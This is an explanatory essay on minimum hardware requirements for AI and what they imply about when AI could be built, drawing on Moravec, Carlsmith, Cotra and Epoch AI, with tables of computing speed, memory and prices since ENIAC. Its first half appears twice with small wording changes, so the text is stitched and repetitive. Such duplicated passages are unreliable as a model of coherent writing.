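# Minimum hardware requirements for AI and what they say about when AI could be built

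## What a hardware requirement can and cannot say about dates

A minimum hardware requirement for AI is the least processing power and memory a computer needs to achieve a stated capability, such as beating a chess champion or doing the intellectual work that people do. Estimates go back to 1950, when Alan Turing estimated how much memory a machine would need to play his imitation game. Forecasters are the main users of such estimates, because the supply of hardware follows steadier trends than the supply of ideas. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wrote in 2016 that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than what kind of computer will perform it.

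The argument in its simplest form takes two quantities. Let C be the least hardware with which anyone can achieve the capability, and let H(t, B) be the hardware that a budget B buys in year t. The capability cannot appear before the first year in which

H(t, B) ≥ C.

This is almost true by definition. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating C, but the budget matters more than one might expect. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that $1,000 would buy a machine with the power of a human brain around 2020. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, expected somebody to build such a machine once it cost $1 million. That moves the date a bit over a decade earlier, because on her figures the price of computation was falling about tenfold every four years. An error in C shifts the date in the same way. At that pace, a tenfold overestimate delays the calculated date by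 four years. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, put the recent rate at tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which would make the delay 10 to 16 years.

Budgets can also shrink. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, recounts that AI researchers of the mid-1960s could use $10 million machines, while many of their successors in the 1990s worked on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. The power behind a typical AI program therefore stayed near one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, even though computers became vastly cheaper. H is what a project can actually get, which may be far less than the best machine in existence.

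### Speed, total computation and memory

C stands for several requirements. Processing speed is the number of operations a machine performs each second. The usual unit is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. Older writers used MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Total computation, measured in FLOP, is the number of operations a task takes, however long the machine needs to perform them. Memory capacity is how much data the machine can hold, and memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between memory and the processor.

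A hardware requirement can be a speed or a total amount of computation, and confusing the two gives the wrong date. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Joe Carlsmith (2020), writing for Open Philanthropy in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, lists a $10,000 graphics processor with a peak speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a $1 billion supercomputer, Fugaku, with a peak of about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At peak speed, the graphics processor would take about 32 years to train GPT-3, and Fugaku would take about three days. A total therefore gives an earliest date only if we also assume how long a project will wait and what its utilization will be, meaning the share of peak speed that a real program achieves.

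Memory bandwidth can limit a program even when the processor is fast enough. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card that *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) uses as its reference point, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second but fetches only 10¹² bytes a second from memory. It can therefore perform about 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and a program that needed a new byte for every operation would run at roughly one per cent of the advertised speed. Speed, capacity and bandwidth have grown at different rates, and a capability can't be built until all three are sufficient.

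### Running, training and discovering

Running a system (inference) means using the finished program to produce outputs. We can use the running requirement to judge whether a laboratory's machines in year t could have run the program at a useful speed if somebody had delivered it, but not whether the laboratory could have produced the program itself.

Training is the computation that sets a neural network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, from data before anyone can use it. It usually takes far more computation than running the finished system, because training involves running the system repeatedly. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games, as Carlsmith notes. How much more computation training must take than running is an open question. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares two answers. Counting the brain's computation,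 raising a child to be a competent engineer at twenty takes about 20 times as much as one year of that engineer's work. The analyst Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. The two answers differ by a factor of about ten million. With a fixed budget and hardware improving tenfold every four years, that difference alone amounts to 28 years of hardware progress.

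Discovering how to build an AI also takes computation. Nobody knows the right design in advance, so researchers try many, most of which fail, and each trial uses a computer. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models software progress as depending on both cognitive labour to design better algorithms and computation to run the experiments that test them. People can to some extent substitute thought for experiments, so the hardware needed for discovery is less definite than the hardware needed to run a known program.

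For a system that learns, hardware normally becomes sufficient to run it first, then to train it, and then to discover how to build it. A program that people write by hand skips the training but not the discovery. The date when hardware could first run a system is a valid lower bound on when it could be built, since a system that cannot run cannot exist in any useful sense, but that bound may be decades too early to be informative.

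### Which programs count

"Least" is defined only relative to a set of programs. If that set includes all possible programs, C could be tiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has guessed that a superintelligence could fit human-level thought onto a 1982 processor. Nobody has a method for computing C over all possible programs, and a related result gives some idea of why. McCarthy (2007) points out in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that proving a program to be the shortest that generates some object, or even close to the shortest, is an unsolvable problem.

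C is higher if we count only the programs that people could find with realistic effort, though we don't know by how much. Yudkowsky guessed that a home computer from 1995 would be enough in this case, after a century or perhaps a thousand years of work. C is higher still if we count only the methods of a particular period, but then we can measure it by seeing what those methods use.

The requirement C falls as methods improve, so the condition becomes H(t, B) ≥ C(t), where both sides change over time. Ignoring the fall in C, or misjudging its speed, can lead to large errors in a forecast. "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, compared the computation that training would require with the computation that would be available, and its estimate for human-level AI centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the forecast's error came from the rate at which methods become more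 efficient. Cotra assumed a gain of about 30% a year, whereas the research institute Epoch later estimated a threefold gain each year.

### Enough is not the least

The most common error in this subject is to treat a working example as a minimum. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to build a bridge and knows of only one other, made of 100,000 bricks. That person can conclude that the minimum is at most 100,000 bricks, but not how much lower it might be, because studying one bridge doesn't establish a limit on how efficiently bridges can be built.

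The brain is the old bridge. Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain and Carlsmith's view that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match it are both estimates of a sufficient amount, and so is any measurement of what an existing model uses. Each caps C from above. The tempting inference goes: the brain computes at rate X, no affordable machine reached X before some year, so AI was impossible before that year. The last step does not follow. What does follow is that from that year on a shortage of speed no longer explains why nobody is running such a system. (Shortages of memory, training or ideas may still explain it.)

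Claiming that AI could not be built before year X requires an argument that less hardware would fail, whatever the program. This is much harder than showing that an amount of hardware is enough, which takes only one working system, because a lower bound has to rule out every program in the relevant set, including those nobody has written. Carlsmith notes the same asymmetry, which applies to all his estimates. The most promising lower bounds are based on how much data any program would have to take in or remember, and they are usually far below what current systems use.

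A task may need less computation than today's programs use for it. McCarthy argued that when computers need a great deal of computation to do as well as people, their designers do not yet understand the mechanisms involved. He gave the example of chess programs, which at the time played at grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions. He expected that better understanding would produce human-level play with far less computation.

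| Evidence | What it establishes about C | What follows about dates |
|---|---|---|
| An existing system does the task with amount X | C is at most X | Once H reaches X, hardware is no longer the obstacle. Nothing follows about earlier years |
| An estimate that the brain's processing amounts to X | C for running is probably at most X, if the estimate holds | The same, with less confidence, and for running only |
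| A proof that every program needs at least Y | C is at least Y | The capability cannot appear before H reaches Y, and may appear much later |
| The best methods of a period need Z | C is Z for people confined to those methods | They must wait for Z, unless somebody finds a better method |
| Attempts with amount W failed | Very little | None by itself: hardware or software may have been lacking |

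### Two stronger claims

Many forecasts that start from hardware claim much more than a bound on the date. Some claim that AI will arrive when the hardware does, or soon after. Moravec wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power", and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he argued that AI performance improves at about the rate at which researchers get faster machines. Shulman and Sandberg found this reasoning in Moravec and others, and in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) they set it out as two premises and a conclusion. The premises are that hardware more powerful than the brain will become inexpensive within several decades, and that once it does, somebody will probably develop the software within two decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

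The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which a hardware bound does not support. Sandberg reported in a blog post about the same work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that critics usually attack this premise. He had some sympathy with them, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without any comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress was limited by ideas and experiments that must come one after another, so that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. Sandberg was writing before the boom in large neural networks, and the evidence since 2020 has been more favourable to Moravec. Even so, according to Epoch figures cited by Astral Codex Ten, the computation in the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year and the efficiency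 of methods threefold, so software accounts for nearly half of the progress.

Grace makes the more modest claim that AI is especially likely around the time when hardware matches the brain. The brain might use simple algorithms, in which case AI would come as soon as a project could afford the hardware. Or it might depend on algorithmic secrets that no realistic amount of hardware could replace, which would make the date of matching hardware basically irrelevant. Most cases lie in between, and some of them put AI close to that date, so the date deserves extra probability. I find no flaw in this argument as far as it goes, but its force depends on how much weight the first possibility gets.

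## What a hardware requirement can and cannot say about dates

A minimum hardware requirement for AI is the least processing power and memory a computer needs for a stated capability, such as beating a chess champion or doing the intellectual work that people do. Estimates go back to 1950, when Alan Turing put a figure on the memory a machine would need to play his imitation game. Forecasters are the main users of such figures, because the supply of hardware follows steadier trends than the supply of ideas. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argued in 2016 that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than what kind of computer will perform it.

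The argument in its simplest form takes two quantities. Let C be the least hardware with which anyone can achieve the capability, and let H(t, B) be the hardware that a budget B buys in year t. The capability cannot appear before the first year in which

H(t, B) ≥ C.

Most of the difficulty lies in estimating C, the computation required, but the budget matters more than one might expect. The roboticist Hans Moravec charted what $1,000 buys and arrived at machines with the power of a human brain around 2020. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, expected somebody to build such a machine by the time it cost $1 million. That larger budget moves the date a bit over a decade earlier, because on her figures the price of computation was falling about tenfold every four years. At that pace, a tenfold overestimate of C delays the calculated date by four years. The delay is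 longer when hardware improves more slowly, and *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), from the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, put the recent rate at tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

Budgets can also shrink. Moravec (1998) recounts in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that AI researchers in the mid-1960s had the use of $10 million machines, while many of their successors in the 1990s worked on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. The computing power behind a typical AI program therefore stayed near one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, even though computers became vastly cheaper. H is what a project can get, which may be far less than the best machine in existence.

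### Speed, total computation and memory

C is shorthand for several requirements. Processing speed is the number of operations a machine performs each second, usually measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), where one operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides a pair of numbers. Older writers used MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Total computation, measured in FLOP, is the number of operations a whole task requires, however long it takes. Memory capacity is the amount of data the machine can hold, and memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between memory and the processor.

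Confusing speed (FLOP/s) with total computation (FLOP) gives the wrong date. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Joe Carlsmith (2020), writing for Open Philanthropy in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, lists a $10,000 graphics processor with a peak speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a $1 billion supercomputer, Fugaku, with about 4 × 10¹⁷. At full speed, the graphics processor would take about 32 years to train GPT-3, and Fugaku about three days. So a total gives an earliest date only if we also assume how long a project will wait and what its utilization will be, meaning the share of peak speed that a real program achieves.

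Memory bandwidth can limit a program even when the processor is fast enough. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card that *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) uses as its reference, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second but fetches only 10¹² bytes a second from memory. It can do about 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so a program that needed a new byte for every operation would run at roughly one per cent of the advertised speed. A capability becomes possible only when hardware has enough speed, memory capacity and bandwidth.

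### Running, training and discovering

Running a system (inference) means using the finished program to produce outputs. We can use the running requirement to judge whether a laboratory's machines in year t could have executed the program at a useful speed if somebody had delivered it. Whether the laboratory could have produced the program is a very different question.

Training is the computation that sets a neural network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, from data before anyone can use it. Training usually takes far more computation than running the finished system, because it involves running the system over and over. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games. How large the gap between training and running must be is an open question, and *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares two answers. Counting the brain's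 computation, raising a child to be a competent engineer at twenty takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. The analyst Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. The two answers differ by a factor of about ten million. With a fixed budget and hardware improving tenfold every four years, it would take 28 years to make up that difference.

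Discovering how to build AI also takes computation, because nobody knows the right design in advance and researchers must test many designs, most of which fail. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models software progress with two inputs, cognitive labour for designing better algorithms and computation for testing them experimentally. People can substitute thought for experiments to some extent, so the amount of hardware needed for discovery is less definite than the amount needed to run a known program.

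Hardware normally becomes sufficient to run a learning system first, then to train it, and then to discover it. A program that people write by hand needs no training but still has to be discovered. A bound based only on running the system is valid, since nobody can use a system that no machine can run, but it may be decades too early to be informative.

### Which programs count

The word "least" has no definite meaning until one says which programs count. If all possible programs count, C could be tiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has guessed that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level thought onto a 1982 processor, and that human ingenuity might eventually fit it onto a 1995 home computer. Nobody has a method for computing this minimum, and a related result suggests why. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) points out that proving a program to be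 the shortest that generates some object, or even close to the shortest, is an unsolvable problem.

C is higher if we count only the programs that people could find with realistic effort, but we don't know by how much. It is higher still if we count only the methods of a particular period, and this is the first case where we can measure something, by seeing what those methods use.

The requirement falls as methods improve, so the condition becomes H(t, B) ≥ C(t), with both sides changing over time. Misjudging how fast C falls can make a forecast badly wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, "Bio Anchors", compared the computation that training would require with the computation that would be available, and its estimate for human-level AI centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the error came from one parameter, the rate at which methods become more efficient. Cotra assumed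 a gain of about 30% a year, whereas later figures from the research institute Epoch put it at threefold.

### Enough is not the least

A working example shows that an amount of hardware is enough, but the minimum may be lower. Carlsmith illustrates this with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a bridge and know of only one other, which is made of 100,000 bricks. You know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you have no idea how much lower the minimum might be, because you have studied one bridge and derived no limit on the efficiency of bridge-building.

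The brain is the old bridge. Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain and Carlsmith's view that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match it are both estimates of a sufficient amount, and so is any measurement of what an existing model uses. Each caps C from above. The tempting inference goes: the brain computes at rate X, no affordable machine reached X before some year, so AI was impossible before that year. The last step does not follow. What does follow is that from that year on a shortage of speed no longer explains why nobody is running such a system. (Shortages of memory, training or ideas may still explain it.)

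A claim that AI could not be built before year X requires an argument that less hardware would fail, whatever the program. This is much harder than showing that an amount is enough, which takes only one working system, because the argument has to rule out every program in the relevant set, including those nobody has written. Carlsmith notes this asymmetry, which applies to all his estimates. The arguments that come closest to a true lower bound are based on counting the data that any program would have to take in or store.

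A task may require much less computation than today's programs use for it. McCarthy argued that when computers need a great deal of computation to do as well as people, the designers do not yet understand the mechanisms involved. He gave the example of chess, which programs of the time played at grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions. He expected that better understanding would produce human-level play with far less computation.

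| Evidence | What it establishes about C | What follows about dates |
|---|---|---|
| An existing system does the task with amount X | C for running is at most X | Once H reaches X, hardware for running is no longer the obstacle. Nothing follows about earlier years |
| An estimate puts the brain's processing at X | C for running is probably at most X, if the estimate holds | The same, with less confidence |
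| A proof that every program needs at least Y | C is at least Y | The capability cannot appear before H reaches Y, and may appear much later |
| The best methods of a period need Z | C is Z for people confined to those methods | They must wait for Z, unless somebody finds a better method |
| Attempts with amount W failed | Very little | Nothing definite: hardware or software may have been lacking |

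### Two stronger claims

Many forecasts that start from hardware claim much more than a bound on when AI could be built, and some hold that AI will arrive when the hardware does, or soon after. Moravec wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power", and Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI performance tends to improve at the rate at which researchers get faster machines. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the premises and conclusion of this reasoning, which they found in Moravec and others: processing power exceeding the brain's will become inexpensive within several decades; once it does, somebody will probably develop the software within two decades; so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

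Any predicted date depends mainly on the premise about software, which a hardware bound does not support. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the same work, Sandberg (2010) reported that critics usually attack this step. He had some sympathy with them, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without any comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suggested that ideas and experiments must come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. Progress since 2020 fits Moravec's view better. Even so, Epoch figures cited by Astral Codex Ten show the computation available for training growing about 3.6-fold a year and the efficiency of methods threefold, which means that software accounts for nearly half of the combined growth.

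Grace makes a more modest claim, that AI is especially likely around the time when hardware matches the brain. One possibility is that the brain uses simple algorithms, and AI comes as soon as a project can afford the hardware. Another is that the brain depends on algorithmic secrets that no realistic amount of hardware could replace, which would make the date when hardware matches the brain basically irrelevant. Most possibilities lie in between, and since some of them put AI close to that date, it deserves extra probability. How much depends on how likely one thinks it is that the brain's algorithms are simple. AI Impacts adds that software better than the brain's could make up for weaker hardware, in which case human-level AI would come before the hardware matched.

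Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), defended Cotra's forecast on similarly modest grounds. He doubted that computation was the only major obstacle, but still put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%, partly because even extremely large training runs would be affordable by then. His "bounding" is a judgement about what would be surprising, so it does not exclude any date.

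John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held nearly the opposite view to Moravec, his former student. He wrote in 2007 that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He said most AI researchers believed that human-level AI needs new fundamental ideas, and he concluded that nobody can predict its date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls working on stereoscopic vision in the early 1970s and finding the laboratory's mainframe hopelessly slow even for that. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Moravec's experience was of the methods then available, while McCarthy was talking about programs that nobody had yet thought of. McCarthy had no such program to show, so his claim about C remained a conjecture.

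### Hardware overhang

In McCarthy's view, the world had been in a hardware overhang since the 1970s, because enough hardware for the capability already existed and only the software was missing. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term more narrowly, for a situation where there is enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. A great many such systems could then follow soon after the first. If the software is developed while the hardware is still expensive, such systems stay rare at first.

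People use the term "compute overhang" differently, and *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) recommends avoiding it or defining it every time. Its author asked some friends what it meant, and their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this concept useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. The overhang has a definite size only relative to programs that people have or might soon find.

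Sandberg used the idea to connect when AI arrives with how fast things change afterward. If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level system will need most of the capacity of the largest computer its builders can afford, leaving little for copies. If software is the constraint, hardware will keep improving until the software is ready, and the builders can then run many copies, or faster ones. He concluded that if AI arrives late, it will probably arrive suddenly.

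His case for a gentle early arrival assumes that running the system is the main demand on hardware. If training demands more, a project with barely enough hardware to train a system will have plenty to run it. If a training run takes a cluster one year and uses as much computation as running one copy for N years, the cluster can then run N copies at once, provided it has enough memory. N is 20 by the engineer's ratio and several hundred million by Karnofsky's.

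## How computing power, memory and prices have grown since the 1940s

ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army began using in 1946, performed about 500 operations a second. The largest AI data centre of 2026 performs about 1.5 × 10²¹, which is 3 × 10¹⁸ times as many. It also costs around 10,000 times as much after inflation, so the speed that a dollar buys has grown roughly 3 × 10¹⁴-fold. On average, it has doubled every 20 months over those eighty years. The pace has varied widely, and memory has grown more slowly than speed.

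The table below uses MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* for the speed and cost of ENIAC and of Titan, a US government supercomputer. The speed of IBM's BlueGene/L comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007). The speeds of the 1993 and 1997 personal computers are Moravec's ratings in MIPS, converted with Nordhaus's factors at roughly 3 × 10⁵ FLOP/s per MIPS. The figures for Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025). Most of the other specifications and launch prices come from the manufacturers.

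| Machine | Year | Speed in FLOP/s | Memory | Price at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1946 | 500 (ten-digit decimal) | about 80 bytes | $487,000 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 1976 | 1.6 × 10⁸ (64-bit) | 8 MB | about $8 million |
| 486 PC | 1993 | about 3 × 10⁶ (10 MIPS) | 4–8 MB | a few thousand dollars |
| Pentium II PC | 1997 | about 3 × 10⁷ (100 MIPS) | 32–64 MB | a few thousand dollars |
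| BlueGene/L | 2006 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ (64-bit, benchmark) | 32 TB | part of a $290 million order for two machines |
| GTX 580 gaming card | 2010 | 1.6 × 10¹² (32-bit) | 1.5 GB | $499 |
| Titan | 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ (64-bit) | 710 TB | $97 million |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 2022 | 8.3 × 10¹³ (32-bit) | 24 GB | $1,599 |
| Nvidia GB300 AI chip | 2025 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ (16-bit) | 288 GB | about $42,000 |
| Colossus | 2025 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ (16-bit) | about 19,000 TB | about $7 billion |
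| Colossus 2 | 2026 | about 1.5 × 10²¹ (16-bit) | about 120,000 TB | roughly $75 billion |

The last row is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts Colossus 2, in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The H100, Nvidia's 2022 AI chip, has become the field's standard unit for comparing computing power. It has 80 GB of memory and a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The price in the last row is scaled up from the $35 billion that Epoch AI gives for an Amazon site with about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The GB300 price is also an estimate, based on Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar.

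### Four ways to count the supply

The hardware to include in H depends on who is assumed to build or run the AI. That could be a person with one cheap machine, the owner of the largest machine in existence, a project with a given budget, or, as an outer limit, everyone pooling their machines.

The date when hardware meets a requirement depends heavily on which hardware one counts. For 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough to match the brain, the dates range from 1997 to 2031. The roughly 80 million PCs sold in 1997 together exceeded it, even at half the speed of the Pentium II. The largest single computer passed it in 2008. In 2010, 630 GTX 580 cards with the same combined peak would have cost a project about $315,000, not counting the computers to put them in. By 2023, one $30,000 H100 came within about one per cent of it. The $1,599 RTX 4090 still falls short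 by a factor of twelve in 32-bit arithmetic, but if speed per dollar doubles every 30 months, a card at that price will get there around 2031.

Moravec used cheap single machines as his standard. They are the right standard for estimating when a hobbyist or a small laboratory could run a program, and they are often the best value. Nordhaus found that Blue Horizon, an IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell PC of 2004. Supercomputer buyers pay extra to have the processors in one place with fast connections between them, which a program needs if its parts must constantly exchange data.

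The largest single machine sets the limit for such a program. Nordhaus reports that the top entry in the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, went from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, growing 87% a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a much lower rate of 45% a year between 1994 and 2023, which can't be right. At that rate, the top speed would have risen from its 1993 level to only about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 2023, but the supercomputer Titan was already several times faster than that in 2012.

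One dataset covers about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Among the 57 that ranked in the world's ten fastest when they started up, performance grew 2.5-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power 2.0-fold. The performance of companies' machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities, and by 2025 the largest public machine had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Growth has since sped up. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

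*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimates that the world's total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock in operation at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 16 million H100s, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. The stock's growth will probably slow, because in the long run a stock cannot grow faster than the additions to it, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock is a poor guide to when somebody will first build a system, since no project can use all of it, but it is a better guide to how many copies could run afterwards.

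Spending by a single project has changed direction more than once. The AI budgets that Moravec described shrank about a thousandfold from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, enough to cancel ten doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. Recent budgets have grown. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier language models has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the computation used to train them fivefold a year since 2020. Pilz and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year.

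MIT FutureTech gives a still higher figure for growth in investment, 4.3-fold a year since 2012, but this is hard to believe. Over fourteen years, spending would have grown about 700 million times, so a project that costs $100 million today would correspond to one that cost 14 cents in 2012. The figure fits the growth of computation much better.

A final training run also uses much less computing power than its owner has. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. A forecaster who infers the available hardware from published training runs may therefore underestimate it by a factor of about ten.

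### The price of computation

Nordhaus assembled the longest price series, covering 253 devices from hand calculation to the PCs of 2006. His unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. Since no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, he linked addition times for early devices, formulas based on arithmetic speed and memory for early computers, and standard benchmark programs for recent ones. Errors could accumulate across these links, so he checked the series against a direct test. A colleague timed a Dell PC on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, which made it 470 billion times as fast as a person. The linked index gave 410 billion, which is close for a series that spans more than a century, though the test covered only simple arithmetic.

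The price of computing changed little before the Second World War. It fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, and dividing 0.693 by the rate gives the halving time, so the price halved every 1.9 years before 1980 and every 1.1 years after. The rate varied even more between individual decades. In the decade from 1975 it was only about 22%, a halving every 3.2 years, and Nordhaus could not find the cause of the slowdown. In the next decade it was 74%, a halving every 11 months.

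Government statistics show a slower fall in prices. The official US price index for computers dropped by 23% a year relative to other prices from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power dropped by 50 to 58%. This is partly because a computer contains much besides its processor. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 chip cost $218 and the Dell PC containing it cost $809. Nordhaus's measure is better suited to forecasting AI, though a project still has to pay for the rest of the machine.

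The fast decline ended some time after his data stop. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that computation kept getting cheaper, but more slowly since the mid-2010s, after accounting for new kinds of chip and cloud computing. Estimates of how fast performance per dollar has grown for graphics processors vary widely, and Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists one as slow as a doubling every 4.4 years. The growth rates of Pilz and colleagues imply a rate in between. If performance grew 2.5-fold a year and cost grew 1.9-fold, performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, which doubles it every 30 months.

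For the years since 2023, Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. It grew 49% a year (90% interval 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A three-year trend that includes only one change of generation is weak evidence about the next ten years. Company accounting also affects these figures. Google and Amazon obtain their own chips near production cost, so Google's TPU v6e appears to give 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, a Blackwell chip. An outside customer would probably not have got such a low price.

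### Number formats and peak speeds

A FLOP counts as one operation however long the numbers are. Scientific programs usually work with 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen decimal digits. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, and Pilz and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2025 AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and partly to 8-bit. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them at once. The electronics site ALLPCB estimates that the special 16-bit circuits in AI chips are roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Part of the increase from Titan's 64-bit speed to Colossus's 16-bit speed therefore comes from using shorter numbers.

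There are two common ways to compare chips whose speed depends on the length of the numbers they process, and the choice affects the result. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only peak speed on 32-bit numbers, which leaves out the circuits that do most of the computation in modern AI. Epoch AI multiplies the peak number of operations by the length of the numbers, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as four 4-bit operations. Nvidia rates the GB300 at 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers but only 2.5 × 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers. By Epoch's measure, it gives about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but at 16 bits it gives only about 1.6 times as much. Which ratio is right depends on whether the program being run still works with 4-bit numbers.

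Most of these speeds are also theoretical peaks. The BlueGene/L figure comes instead from a benchmark program, and Nordhaus suspected that IBM had tuned the machine to it. Actual programs run slower. MIT FutureTech assumes 40% utilization for an H100 and 25% for Titan, and its support for the Titan figure is that two language models judged it reasonable. A twofold error in utilization shifts a calculated date as much as a twofold error in the hardware requirement.

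Peak speed can also understate growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's index for running AI models includes memory and the connections between chips, which had improved faster than arithmetic.

### Memory

Old personal computers had far more memory relative to their speed than a modern GPU does, though the amounts were tiny. The 486 PC in the table had about two bytes of memory for each operation per second, while the RTX 4090 has one byte for every 3,500 operations per second.

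Memory has grown more slowly than speed over the whole period. In Nordhaus's sample, the median machine of 2000–2006 had about 4 million times as much fast memory as the median machine of the 1940s, but 500 million times as much computing power. Median memory even fell between the 1970s and the 1980s, presumably because small personal computers entered the sample. Memory per dollar has also grown more slowly than speed per dollar. If we divide each machine's memory by its whole price, a dollar bought one byte in a Cray-1 and 15 million bytes in an RTX 4090. Memory per dollar therefore doubled about every 23 months, before adjusting for inflation. Speed per dollar rose 2.6 billionfold between the same two machines, doubling about every 18 months.

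Disk storage is cheaper than working memory but too slow to replace it in most programs. According to AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015), the price of disk storage fell tenfold about every 4.6 years in the long run, but hardly at all between 2011 and 2015, when a terabyte cost around $30. HumanProgress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation* gives a later figure equivalent to $19 per terabyte.

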